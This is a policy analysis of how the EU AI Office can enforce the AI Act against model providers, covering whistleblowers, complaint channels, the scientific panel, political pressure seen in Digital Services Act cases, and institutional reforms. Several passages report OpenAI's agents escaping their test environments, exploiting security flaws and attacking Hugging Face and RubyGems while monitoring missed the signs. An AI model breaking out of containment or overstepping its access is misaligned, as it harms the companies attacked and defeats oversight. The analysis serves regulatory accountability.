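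The Commission sent its first requests for information about GPAI models on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler described, and this restarted the five-year limitation period for any earlier conduct the requests covered. The Commission could therefore fine a company for that conduct as late as August 2031, even if it took no further steps before then. By that time, the company would probably have replaced the model several times.

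## Reports from employees, business customers and the scientific panel

The Commission is more likely to act before a model is obsolete if it hears about problems early, and people inside the company usually know first. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that OpenAI could release the models on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* report carried by The Straits Times. According to OpenAI's own account of the breach, reported in Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), the company also missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

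A company may leave out employees' warnings when it answers questions. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a later letter in which lawmakers said that OpenAI's reply of 31 August to a member of the US Congress did not mention the employees' warnings. With about 92 staff-days for each model, the AI Office could read every document a company filed and still not find such warnings. A message from either employee would have told the Office which tests to ask about.

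### The whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) says that employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that they can send documents in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox while remaining anonymous. The inbox is important because a first tip is often too vague to act on, and officials may need to ask which model it concerns or where the logs are. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* notes that reports go directly to the AI Office instead of a national authority. This makes sense for GPAI models because national authorities cannot enforce Chapter V.

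Article 87 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive to reports of breaches of the Act, but this protection only began on 2 August 2026. For about eight months before then, the Commission was inviting reports from people whose employers might have been free to fire them for reporting. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported that the Commission acknowledged the gap and stressed its use of encryption. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, thought existing rules on product safety might already protect some whistleblowers.

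The Directive bans dismissal, demotion, pay cuts, harassment and other retaliation against whistleblowers. If a whistleblower suffers any of these, the employer has to prove that it had a different reason. The Future of Life Institute says that people are protected even if they are wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported. The Directive also covers former staff, job applicants, and colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report.

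It is unclear whether the Directive covers risks from models that a company uses only internally. An engineer worried about an unreleased model would have to judge a question on which lawyers disagree before knowing whether it was safe to report. Protection also depends on national laws, and the Commission found in 2024 that several countries had implemented the Directive poorly. The Future of Life Institute therefore expects people to be best protected if they report to a national authority, which can pass the information on. Under the Directive, people who report directly to EU institutions are entitled to the same protection, but national courts would still have to enforce it.

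### Staff outside the EU

Most of the people who develop the leading models work in the United States or London. AIWI says that these people can use the AI Office's tool, but that the Directive protects them only if EU law governs their contract. In the Future of Life Institute's view, the Directive also protects someone who works in the EU under a foreign contract.

| Where the engineer works | Contract | Can use the tool | Protected by the Directive |
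|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin | Irish | Yes | Yes |
| Dublin | Californian | Yes | Probably |
| San Francisco | Irish | Yes | Yes |
| San Francisco | Californian | Yes | No |

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, helps some of the engineers in the last row. According to Cleary Gottlieb, it bans company policies that prevent covered employees from making reports under the law, and requires an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. But the law protects reports to the company, California's attorney general and federal authorities, and does not mention foreign regulators. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report violations of US federal law. An engineer in San Francisco who tells the AI Office about a breach of Article 55 therefore relies mainly on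 anonymity.

The Commission has failed to protect an informant before. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, told the Commission about the company's anticompetitive contracts. The Commission later gave Roche copies of documents that helped the company identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested and prosecuted him for economic espionage. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for only half of his losses, partly because he had not warned it that the documents could identify him. The AI Office should ask every anonymous source which details could identify them before it quotes anything to the company.

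### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

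Constantin wrote that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. The disappearing messages fit either account, since people use them when leaking secrets and when they are afraid of losing their jobs over an honest conversation. In late October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

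The Whistleblowing Directive might not have helped the researchers even if their contracts had been Irish. It protects reports made within the company or to an authority, and public disclosures in limited circumstances, for example when an authority has failed to respond within three months or there is an imminent danger to the public. A private chat with a researcher at another organisation is none of these. METR was investigating at OpenAI's invitation, but that did not necessarily make METR an official reporting channel.

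Companies need to stop staff from giving away model designs. But OpenAI has not said publicly which conversations broke its rules, so employees who want to help an evaluator cannot tell what is safe to discuss. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had already discouraged people from speaking freely. Evaluators working inside companies will learn much less if staff avoid them.

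### Wider protection for employees

The EU can regulate companies that sell models in Europe, although it cannot rewrite Californian employment contracts. An amendment to the AI Act could prohibit providers from retaliating against anyone who reports to the AI Office, wherever that person works. The Commission could then fine a provider under Article 101 for retaliating, but it could not get the employee's job back.

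The main difficulty is that the Commission would have to decide why someone had been dismissed. In the OpenAI case, it would need to read the messages and judge whether the researchers had revealed trade secrets, which could take months. Limiting the rule to reports to a public authority would avoid many such disputes, because the AI Office would know what it had received and when.

Conversations with evaluators need a different solution. The Directive allows an outside organisation to run a company's internal reporting channel, so a company could give its embedded evaluator that role. Employees would then know that they could take safety concerns to an evaluator such as METR, and the company could still forbid them to share model designs unrelated to the concern. The next version of the Code of Practice could ask signatories to do this. The current Code already says that one sign of a healthy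 risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks, but an employee could hardly enforce that in court.

The EU could also pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The US programme pays them 10–30% of the money collected in successful cases and, according to the Future of Life Institute, has led to more than $6.3 billion in monetary sanctions since 2010. A 10% reward from a €300 million fine would be €30 million, enough to make up for a lost career, so rewards would help most where the EU cannot offer legal protection. But they might also tempt someone to wait until a small breach became a large one. Legal protection should come first, because most employees who notice a problem will want to keep their jobs. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) adds that protection is not enough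 without an agency that has the power to act on reports.

### Complaints from downstream providers

Businesses that build on a model may notice faults its provider has missed or not disclosed. A company that makes medical software, for example, might find that an update has made the underlying model less reliable and that the provider left the change out of its documentation. Article 89 of the Act lets such a company complain to the AI Office that the provider has breached Articles 53 to 55.

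The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to show that they are downstream providers, give reasons for the complaint and supply enough information to assess the alleged breach. Complaints cannot be anonymous, although the Commission promises to treat them confidentially. It refers people who want anonymity to the whistleblower tool, but that tool is for people with a professional connection to the model provider, and it is unclear whether an engineer at one of the provider's customers qualifies.

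A complainant may depend on the provider it is reporting. Uuk warned that the provider could respond by raising the customer's prices, giving it worse access or cutting it off. He wanted the Proceedings Regulation to treat complainants' identities as confidential by default, with the same protection as business secrets, and to let the Commission reveal an identity only through a reasoned decision.

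The final version has no such rule. The European Commission gave complainants one specific right, which is to express their views before it closes proceedings that began with their complaint. They do not have this right if the Commission never opens proceedings. The general rules protect "confidential information of any natural or legal person", which could include a complainant's name, but complainants may have to ask for this protection. If the Commission asks them to mark what is confidential and they do not, it may treat the information as not confidential.

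Anyone who voluntarily sends documents for a case agrees that the accused company may get access to them. The company's own staff would see only redacted copies, but they could still recognise a customer from the date of a fault or a description of the customer's product.

Uuk's proposal would cost almost nothing, and the Commission could adopt it by amending its own regulation. The Commission could also make complainants harder to identify by asking several providers the same question, or by using the complaint only as a lead and getting the evidence from the provider. When the provider will guess who complained anyway, a ban on retaliation would help more than secrecy. The Digital Markets Act already forbids the largest platforms to stop business users from complaining to the authorities. An equivalent in the AI Act should specify that cutting off access or raising prices because of a complaint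 is a breach. The provider could still end the contract of a customer that did not pay its bills.

### What the scientific panel can find out

The scientific panel has no commercial relationship to protect when it warns the AI Office. The European Commission appoints its members for renewable two-year terms. At least four fifths must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, so no more than 12 of the 60 can come from elsewhere. No country in this group may have more than three members. Like the rules for the AI Office's staff, these rules exclude many people with experience of testing advanced models.

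A qualified alert needs 31 votes, a simple majority of all the scientific panel's members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or request measures. It can also close the alert without having to give reasons. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start once the panel has supplied it. If it decides to act, three panel members advise the Commission on the measure.

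Getting evidence for an alert is harder than voting on one. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider if:

- a member whom the Commission has appointed as rapporteur, the person in charge of a particular task, makes the request;
- at least a third of the panel, or 20 members, authorise it;
- the rapporteur shows that the task would be impossible without the information, and asks for no more than necessary;
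- the AI Office agrees that the request is necessary and proportionate.

Members may start work on an alert on their own initiative, but they cannot make such a request without an appointed rapporteur. Even when the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and two contributors may read them. At least 28 of the 31 members who vote for an alert must therefore rely on what these three tell them. This restriction protects trade secrets, but a cautious scientist might well refuse to accuse a company based on evidence she has not seen. Giving every voting member a redacted summary would help without revealing much more.

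The Commission pays scientific panel members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, so the panel is least likely to investigate something the Office has overlooked. Paying three members for ten days' work each on an alert, at an assumed €500 a day, would cost €15,000, and ten such alerts a year would cost €150,000. The Commission could discourage members from starting projects just for the money by requiring ten other members to approve the work first.

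The Commission could make these changes in its rules for the panel without amending the Act. It should also have to explain to the panel why it has closed an alert, as it already must when it refuses a request for information. Otherwise members will not know whether their evidence was weak or the AI Office had no time.

### Evidence from researchers and civil society

People with no commercial or professional connection to a provider have no formal way to complain about its model. The general form for citizens and organisations, described in the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, covers AI systems and expressly excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. A university researcher who believes a company's tests for biological risk are inadequate can still write to the AI Office. Like anyone who writes to an EU institution, the researcher is entitled to an answer, but the letter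 does not count as a formal complaint.

People outside the regulator sometimes know more than it does. Outside researchers, for example, published the account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems. Uuk proposed letting independent researchers, civil society groups and affected businesses submit evidence during enforcement proceedings, as third parties can in EU competition cases. The final Proceedings Regulation did not include this proposal.

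The scientific panel offers a partial substitute. If three members ask, its chair may call a hearing to gather evidence from outsiders. The Commission must publish the hearing's participants and conclusions, so a hearing would suit a debate about testing methods better than a report of an unfixed security flaw. The AI Office should also open an online form for evidence about GPAI models, with a secure option for dangerous findings. It could do so without waiting for an amendment or for formal proceedings to begin.

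### Weak and tactical complaints

More channels will bring more bad reports. A customer might complain to get a better price, or a competitor might time a complaint to disrupt the launch of a new model. People can also use AI to write a long, convincing complaint in minutes.

Suppose the AI Office receives 500 reports a year and spends five days on each. That would take 2,500 staff-days, almost all of the 2,750 that, in the earlier calculation, the safety unit's technical staff can spend on models. If staff instead spent a quarter of a day reading each report and chose 50 to investigate for five days each, the total would be 375 staff-days. Lawyers or junior staff could do much of the first reading.

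The Office should look first for a fact it can check, such as a missing document or the date of an incident. A short form would make this easier than an open invitation to send arguments. The Office should give higher priority to reports from different people about the same fault, unless those people appear to have copied one another.

Complainants in EU competition cases can get a formal rejection and challenge it in court. Giving the same right to people who complain about GPAI models would make their complaints harder for the Commission to ignore, but officials would have to write a defensible decision on every weak one. For now, a brief explanation to downstream providers would be enough. The Office could also publish yearly figures on how many reports it received through each channel, how many led to a request for information and how long it took to reply.

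## Political pressure and independence: lessons from the Digital Services Act

Even a well-documented report has no effect if the Commission shelves the case for fear of conflict with the US government. The AI Office has not had its powers long enough to show how likely this is. But the Commission has enforced the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest online platforms since August 2023, through the same department that houses the AI Office. Its first DSA fine, against Elon Musk's platform X, took almost two years and came during a trade dispute with the United States.

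### The case against X

The European Commission publishes a dated list of the main steps in its DSA cases, so outsiders can work out how long each one took. It sent X a first request for information on 12 October 2023 and opened formal proceedings on 18 December. Some of its suspicions were about transparency: the blue checkmarks X sold to users, its public archive of advertisements, and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. Others were about illegal content and attempts to manipulate information on the platform. The preliminary findings of July 2024 covered only transparency (European Commission, *Commission sends preliminary findings to X*, 2024).

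On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025), anyone could buy "verified" status without a meaningful identity check, the advertising archive left out who had paid for an advertisement, and X's terms stopped eligible researchers from collecting public data. The Commission did not decide whether X had done enough about illegal content or manipulation. Its list, last updated on 6 November 2026, still shows no findings on either, almost three years after the case began.

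Musk responded to the fine by calling for the EU to be abolished, according to Out-Law News' *European Commission slaps X with €120 million fine*. X nevertheless submitted a plan to improve its advertising archive and give researchers free access to public data. The Board for Digital Services, which represents the national regulators, found the plan insufficient, largely because of its audit arrangements. The Commission clarified several points and accepted the plan anyway, according to its *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X then had six months to carry it out.

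| Stage of the X case | End date | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First request for information to opening of proceedings | 18 December 2023 | 67 |
| Opening to preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | 207 |
| Preliminary findings to fine | 5 December 2025 | 511 |
| Fine to acceptance of the action plan | 15 July 2026 | 222 |
| Time allowed to carry out the plan | 15 January 2027 | 184 |

The process will have taken 1,191 days, more than three years, if X meets the last deadline. Most of that time passed after the Commission told X what it thought was wrong.

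X and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, in the first challenge to a DSA enforcement action to reach that court. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) objects that the Commission imposed the fine jointly on Musk and his companies and referred to the turnover of "the single economic unit ultimately controlled by Elon Musk". If the court decides that the Commission looked too far beyond the company running the platform, AI companies will use the same argument against fines based on a whole group's turnover.

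### Settlements with TikTok

On the day it fined X, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok to make its advertising more transparent (Brandstätter and Newman, 2025, *X fined €120m for breach of EU's Digital Services Act*). The cases overlapped closely because TikTok's advertising archive had also fallen short. The Commission had opened the TikTok case on 19 February 2024 and sent preliminary findings on 15 May 2025.

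The TikTok settlement took 655 days from opening to commitments, only 63 fewer than the X case took to reach a fine. But the settlement came 204 days after preliminary findings, compared with 511 days for the X fine. The Commission also avoided a further seven months of discussion about an action plan, and a company is unlikely to challenge its own commitments in court. In exchange, the Commission gave up a fine and a formal finding of infringement that might have warned other platforms.

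An earlier TikTok case ended much faster. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos, and said it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and on 5 August, 105 days after the case opened, the Commission accepted its commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The threat of such an emergency order probably sped up the case. The AI Office may not be able to make the same threat, because the legal basis for its power to order interim measures against model providers is doubtful.

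### The American response

President Trump has treated EU fines on American technology companies as a trade issue since early in his second term. During the 2025 trade talks, he compared them to "overseas extortion", according to *Brussels stalls probe into Elon Musk’s X amid US trade talks* (2025), a *Financial Times* article published in The Irish Times. That August, the EU and the US disagreed over a joint trade statement because the US wanted to leave room for concessions on the DSA. Bloomberg Law's *EU-US Trade Statement Held Up Over Digital Laws, FT Says* (2025) reported that Trump did not plan to lower tariffs on European cars until the statement was ready.

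The US went beyond trade threats after the X fine. On 23 December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the DSA, and on four people from organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Because these sanctions target individuals, an official considering whether to sign a decision may worry more about a personal sanction than about a tariff.

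In July 2026, 25 members of Congress urged Trump to open trade investigations into the EU's technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and the next day Trump announced an investigation. He predicted that the fines would be "entirely reversed" and that the EU would soon face "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

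The Justice Department then applied to support X in court on 24 September. Regnier replied that the Commission had "a solid case" and expected no effect on the trade talks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

### What the pressure changed

The clearest evidence that American pressure affected a decision comes from a competition case. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, planned to fine Google on 1 September 2025 for abusing its position in online advertising. *Google’s adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions* (Crofts, Vasant and Hirst, 2025) reported that the Commission put the fine on hold hours before the announcement, after opposition from the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, and lobbying from Washington. Insurance Journal's *Google Adtech Fine on Hold as EU Awaits Lower US Car Duties* (2025) cites three people who said the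 regulators were waiting for the US to cut car tariffs from 27.5% to 15%.

Šefčovič did not deny stepping in. He said that using internal procedures was "nothing out of the ordinary" (Crofts, 2025, *Šefčovič says ‘procedures exist for a reason’ after blocking EU’s Google fine*). But the delay lasted only four days. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion on 5 September (Macfarlanes, *Google AdTech case highlights growing politicisation of competition enforcement*), and the US formalised the tariff cut later that month.

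People disagreed about the delay. The chairman of Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the German government on competition, said competition policy "must not become a pawn of the Trump administration", according to Briefly's *Google adtech fine on hold as EU awaits lower US car duties*. *Blackmail or realpolitik?* (Di Sario, 2025) reported that some analysts thought the delay was good strategy. The size of the eventual fine supports the analysts, but the Monopolies Commission has a point about the precedent, because companies and governments now know that a call to the right commissioner can stop an announcement on the morning it is due.

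The evidence about X is weaker. In July 2025 three officials told the *Financial Times* that the Commission would miss its target of finishing the investigation before the summer break, and would probably decide once the trade talks were clearer. One said, "It's all tied up." The Commission insisted that enforcement was independent of the negotiations. A month later, *EU's X investigation under DSA delayed by procedures, not politics* (Newman, 2025) attributed the delay to the Commission's wish to get the procedure right in its first major DSA case.

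The dates partly support Newman. The EU and the US published their joint trade statement on 21 August 2025, and the Commission took another 106 days to fine X. Even if it would otherwise have fined X on 31 July, politics would account for 127 of the 718 days between the opening of the case and the fine, or 18%. The rest was due to the ordinary speed of the procedure. The two explanations are compatible, because lawyers take more care over a decision when they expect a hostile government to examine it.

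There is no public evidence that pressure reduced a fine, but Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Adtech Fine Delayed as EU Frets Over Trump Backlash* (2025) reports that senior Commission officials worried about both the severity and the timing of the Google decision. X's fine might seem lenient compared with other DSA fines.

| Company | Opening to preliminary findings | Preliminary findings to fine | Total | Fine |
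|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 207 days | 511 days | 718 days | €120 million |
| Temu | 270 days | 304 days | 574 days | €200 million |
| AliExpress | 461 days | 397 days | 858 days | €550 million |

Temu and AliExpress, both shopping platforms with Chinese owners, paid more than X. But their cases were about risks from illegal products, and the companies differ in size, so the amounts are weak evidence for or against favouritism. The timing of decisions is no clearer as evidence. On 24 October 2025 the Commission sent both Meta and TikTok preliminary findings about researchers' access to data, and a year later it had not announced a final decision on that issue for either company. If it was delaying Meta's decision to please Washington, it had no obvious reason to delay TikTok's too.

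Political pressure may have had effects that a timeline would not show, such as discouraging the Commission from opening a case. The Commission has not yet decided the part of its X investigation most open to American accusations of censorship. Because that part is also harder to prove than the allegation that X's checkmark was misleading, outsiders cannot tell whether pressure or difficulty of proof explains the delay.

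### How AI cases differ from platform cases

The X investigation suggests that cases against AI companies will be slower than cases about publicly visible breaches, because careless testing inside a company is as hidden from outsiders as X's recommendation algorithms. Anyone with an account could see X's checkmarks, and researchers could test its advertising archive themselves. To examine the algorithms, the Commission had to order X in January 2025 to keep documents and give access to technical interfaces. The Commission reached a decision on the checkmarks and the advertising archive in two years, but was still investigating the algorithms after three.

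Visible harm does not guarantee a quick decision either. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users got Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to undress real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and in one it had called the spread of such images a "low risk item". The Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026 and had still not reached a decision more than ten months later. An AI company could similarly leave an internal agent out of its Safety and Security Framework, and no user would notice.

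AI models also change faster than platforms. A provider that releases three models a year would release about six in the 718 days the Commission took to fine X. If a case against OpenAI opened in mid-January 2027 and moved at the same speed, the fine would come at the start of 2029 and the company would have until February 2030 to correct the problem. A fine that late could still deter other companies, but the correction would be useless unless it covered the company's testing practices in general, not just one model.

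The early stages of enforcement may matter more than the fine. Christoph thinks platforms began to take the DSA more seriously when the Commission opened cases and published preliminary findings, even though it fined nobody in the first year. So far the AI Office is working at a similar pace to the Commission under the DSA, which took 67 days to move from its first request to a formal case against X. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years".

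The politics may be somewhat easier for AI safety. An order to keep agents inside their test environments has nothing to do with free speech, the victim of the best-known escape was an American company, and American authorities are also asking questions about it. But the Justice Department's complaint that the EU regulates companies outside its territory would be more persuasive in a case about tests in California than in the case against X, which has more than 100 million monthly users in the EU.

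### Who decides at the Commission

One problem with the AI Office's place in the Commission is that its department, like most of the Office's own units, also promotes European AI. An official who wants Mistral to succeed may be reluctant to investigate it. If the Office fines OpenAI, American critics can say it is helping a European competitor. There is no evidence that either has happened, but a regulator with no industrial policy to pursue would be easier to defend.

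The second problem is that commissioners take the final decision on a fine, and the Google case shows how a colleague with another portfolio can delay it. Šefčovič was doing his job, since the 30% tariff that Trump threatened in July 2025 could have eliminated far more European jobs than a short delay to a competition fine, and somebody in the EU has to weigh that. But this weighing happens in private. If the Commission decides not to restrict a dangerous model, the public should be able to tell whether its specialists thought the model was safe or its trade negotiators thought the restriction would hurt trade too much.

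### An independent agency

An independent agency could solve most of the first problem and part of the second. Its director would serve a fixed term and take no instructions from commissioners, so a trade commissioner could not postpone its decisions on the morning of an announcement. The agency also would not fund AI companies, and it would be better able to answer the charge that the EU fines American companies to help European ones.

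EU law limits what such an agency could do. In Meroni (1958), the Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers but not wide discretion over policy. The Court has since become more flexible, and in 2014 it upheld the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall, because the law set precise conditions for a ban. The authority also fines credit rating agencies according to a detailed list of infringements and amounts.

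An AI agency could therefore probably evaluate models and impose fines for specific failures, such as refusing access or not reporting an incident. Parliament and the Council would have to make the duties in Article 55 much more precise before the agency could safely fine companies for poor testing. The decision to take a major model off the European market involves the most discretion, so it might have to stay with the Commission. The US would also resist that decision the most.

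Setting up an agency takes years. The Commission proposed the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority in July 2021, and the authority is due to begin supervising banks directly in January 2028, almost six and a half years later. On the same schedule, an AI agency proposed in January 2027 would be ready in mid-2033. If the Commission waited for its 2029 report on whether the EU needs such an agency, the agency would be ready in 2036. Experienced staff might leave the AI Office in the meantime because they would not know whether their jobs would move.

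Member states might also agree to an agency only if it were weak. In February 2026 they were discussing a draft that would have given the AI Office more to supervise but put new limits on its enforcement powers, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Moves to Strengthen AI Watchdog While Curbing Its Powers* (2026). An agency would need a new law and a location, and governments bargain hard over both.

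Commissioners can also be useful in a confrontation with a foreign government. The Commission negotiates trade for the whole EU and can respond to a tariff with one of its own. An agency director can do neither, and might be more vulnerable to a visa ban than a serving commissioner. Independence protects a regulator from its own politicians but gives it no means of resisting a foreign government. For the next few years, the EU would do better to make the existing Office more independent than to wait for a new body.

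### More independence inside the Commission

The Commission has set up an independent office within itself before. In 1999, weeks after resigning over fraud and mismanagement, it created the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF) by its own decision. OLAF is part of the Commission, but its director may not take instructions on investigations from the Commission or any government, and can sue the Commission to protect that independence. OLAF opened on 1 June, less than three months after the resignations.

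The Commission could give the head of the AI safety unit similar protection and move the unit out of the department that promotes AI. The unit would decide whom to question, which models to evaluate and what the evidence showed. Commissioners would still decide on fines and recalls, but the unit would first give them a written recommendation. If they rejected it or left it unanswered for 30 days, they would have to publish their reasons, including any concerns about trade, after removing confidential facts.

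The Commission could do this without an amendment to the Act, but it would have to limit its own freedom, which it did in 1999 only after a scandal. A separate unit would also lose some daily contact with the people who know the European AI industry best, although they could still advise it.

### Deadlines, priorities and reports to Parliament

The *Financial Times* pointed out that the DSA has no clear deadlines, which makes it easier for the Commission to wait for a politically convenient moment to act. The AI Act has the same weakness, because nothing requires the Commission to finish a case before the time limit for fines runs out.

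The Digital Markets Act sets the Commission a 12-month target for finishing such cases. The Commission opened cases against Apple, Meta and Google on 25 March 2024. It fined Apple and Meta after 394 days, only a month late and shortly after Trump had announced new tariffs. It took 850 days to fine Google. A target can help, but a regulator can easily ignore it if missing it has no consequences.

For the AI Act, the Commission could promise to decide within 60 days of receiving a company's answers whether to open a case, to send any preliminary findings within six months of opening it, and to finish within a year. If it missed a deadline, it should explain why to Parliament and set a new date. A missed deadline should not end the case, because that would give companies a reason to delay. Deadlines could also lead officials to rush a difficult case and lose it in court, so officials should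 be able to extend them when they need a long evaluation.

Publishing its enforcement priorities would help the AI Office answer the accusation that the EU singles out American companies. The Office could announce that in 2027 it would check how every provider of a GPAI model with systemic risk contains its agents during tests. A request to OpenAI would then look much less like a reaction to a trade dispute, particularly if Mistral received the same one. Companies might neglect whatever was not on the list, so the Office should reserve perhaps a third of its time for unannounced checks.

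Parliament needs regular information to notice when cases stall. In a 2025 answer to a *Parliamentary question*, Virkkunen said that the findings of open DSA investigations are confidential. That is reasonable, since members of Parliament might leak them or press for a particular result. But the Commission could tell Parliament every six months how many cases are open, how old they are and what stage they have reached, since none of these are findings. It could share details that might damage a case in a closed session.

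Parliament has few ways to punish the Commission for delay. It can ask questions and put pressure on the budget, but it can only dismiss all the commissioners together, and it is very unlikely to do that over one late AI case. A report would still make a delay more embarrassing, especially if the Commission also had to record every request from a commissioner or a foreign government to postpone a decision, and publish the record when the case ended.

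The AI Office could start by publishing a dated list of its formal requests for information, evaluations, opened cases and decisions, like the one for the DSA. Each entry would name the company unless doing so would endanger an investigation. The Commission already names platforms that receive DSA requests, so AI companies could hardly call this unfair. An official could update the page in a few minutes, and people would not have to rely on newspaper reports to learn when OpenAI and Anthropic received their first questions.

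## What each reform costs, who can adopt it and what it displaces

The AI Office could publish a list of its enforcement steps this month, but it would need a change in the law to impose periodic penalty payments on a model provider. An independent agency would probably not open before 2033. Some reforms would also make others harder to carry out, mostly because they need the same small group of specialists or the goodwill of the same companies.

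### Decisions the Commission can take alone

The easiest reforms need only a management decision by the AI Office. It can send a short formal request after every incident, open a call for outside experts, collect evidence from researchers and announce its priorities. No law sets a date for any of these steps. A request can go out within days, while a call for experts would take a few months.

Model evaluations take longer to arrange because the Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which next meets in early March 2027, according to Uuk. The Act does not require a meeting for this consultation, so the Office should agree on a written procedure with the Board before an urgent case arises.

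Protecting the AI safety unit from political instructions would require a collective decision by the commissioners. Without a scandal like the one that led to the anti-fraud office in 1999, that would probably take until mid-2027 or later.

### Updating the Code of Practice

According to the European Commission, the AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. The Office organises the drafting, and the Commission and the Board judge whether the result covers Articles 53 and 55. Each company then decides whether to sign the new version. The first Code took just over nine months from its opening meeting in September 2024 to publication, and missed the Act's deadline by ten weeks. At that pace, an update that began in January 2027 could be ready in October.

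The Commission has less power over companies that refuse to sign the Code than it did a year ago. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Digital Omnibus on AI removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it "general validity" in the EU. The Commission can still write common rules for Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. If companies rejected a stronger Code, the Office could conclude that the existing one no longer covers their duties, and the Commission could then write rules that also bind non-signatories such as Meta. Those rules could define adequate access for outside testers, but they probably could not require every provider to hire such testers, because Recital 114 allows internal testing.

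Some improvements do not require a new Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It explains four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and gives companies a checklist for assigning them. The Code is also vague about how much access an outside evaluator needs, which a similar study could explain. Companies would not have to follow the study, but the Office could compare their Safety and Security Frameworks with it.

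### Changing an implementing regulation

The Commission can amend the Proceedings Regulation or its rules for the scientific panel without Parliament's approval. A committee of national officials votes on the draft and can block it by a qualified majority. The Proceedings Regulation was adopted 130 days after its draft was published and entered into force after 151. At that speed, an amendment published in draft in January 2027 would apply from June.

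This is the best route for keeping complainants' identities confidential, paying panel members to prepare alerts, and requiring a public summary of each evaluation. The Commission has no deadline to act, and its officials are still finishing the similar rules for AI systems. Reopening the text would also give companies another chance to oppose provisions they dislike, such as the one on logging. The law firm CMS advised providers to consider submitting feedback on the first draft, and providers would do so again.

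### The EU budget for 2028 to 2034

A large increase in staff depends on the EU's next seven-year budget, which every member state and the European Parliament must approve. A summit in late November ended without agreement, and Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reported serious doubt about a deal by the end of the year. Leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December, according to Europa Press' *Los líderes de la UE retomarán en diciembre la negociación del presupuesto* (2026).

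The EU budget talks could easily continue into 2027. France and Italy did not want to commit to a December deadline because they thought time pressure would weaken their position, according to Daily Baltic's *EU governments resist year-end deadline for next budget deal* (2026). France, Italy and Poland also hold elections in 2027. If there is no agreement by the end of that year, the EU treaties extend the 2027 spending limits, which would make a big increase for the AI Office harder.

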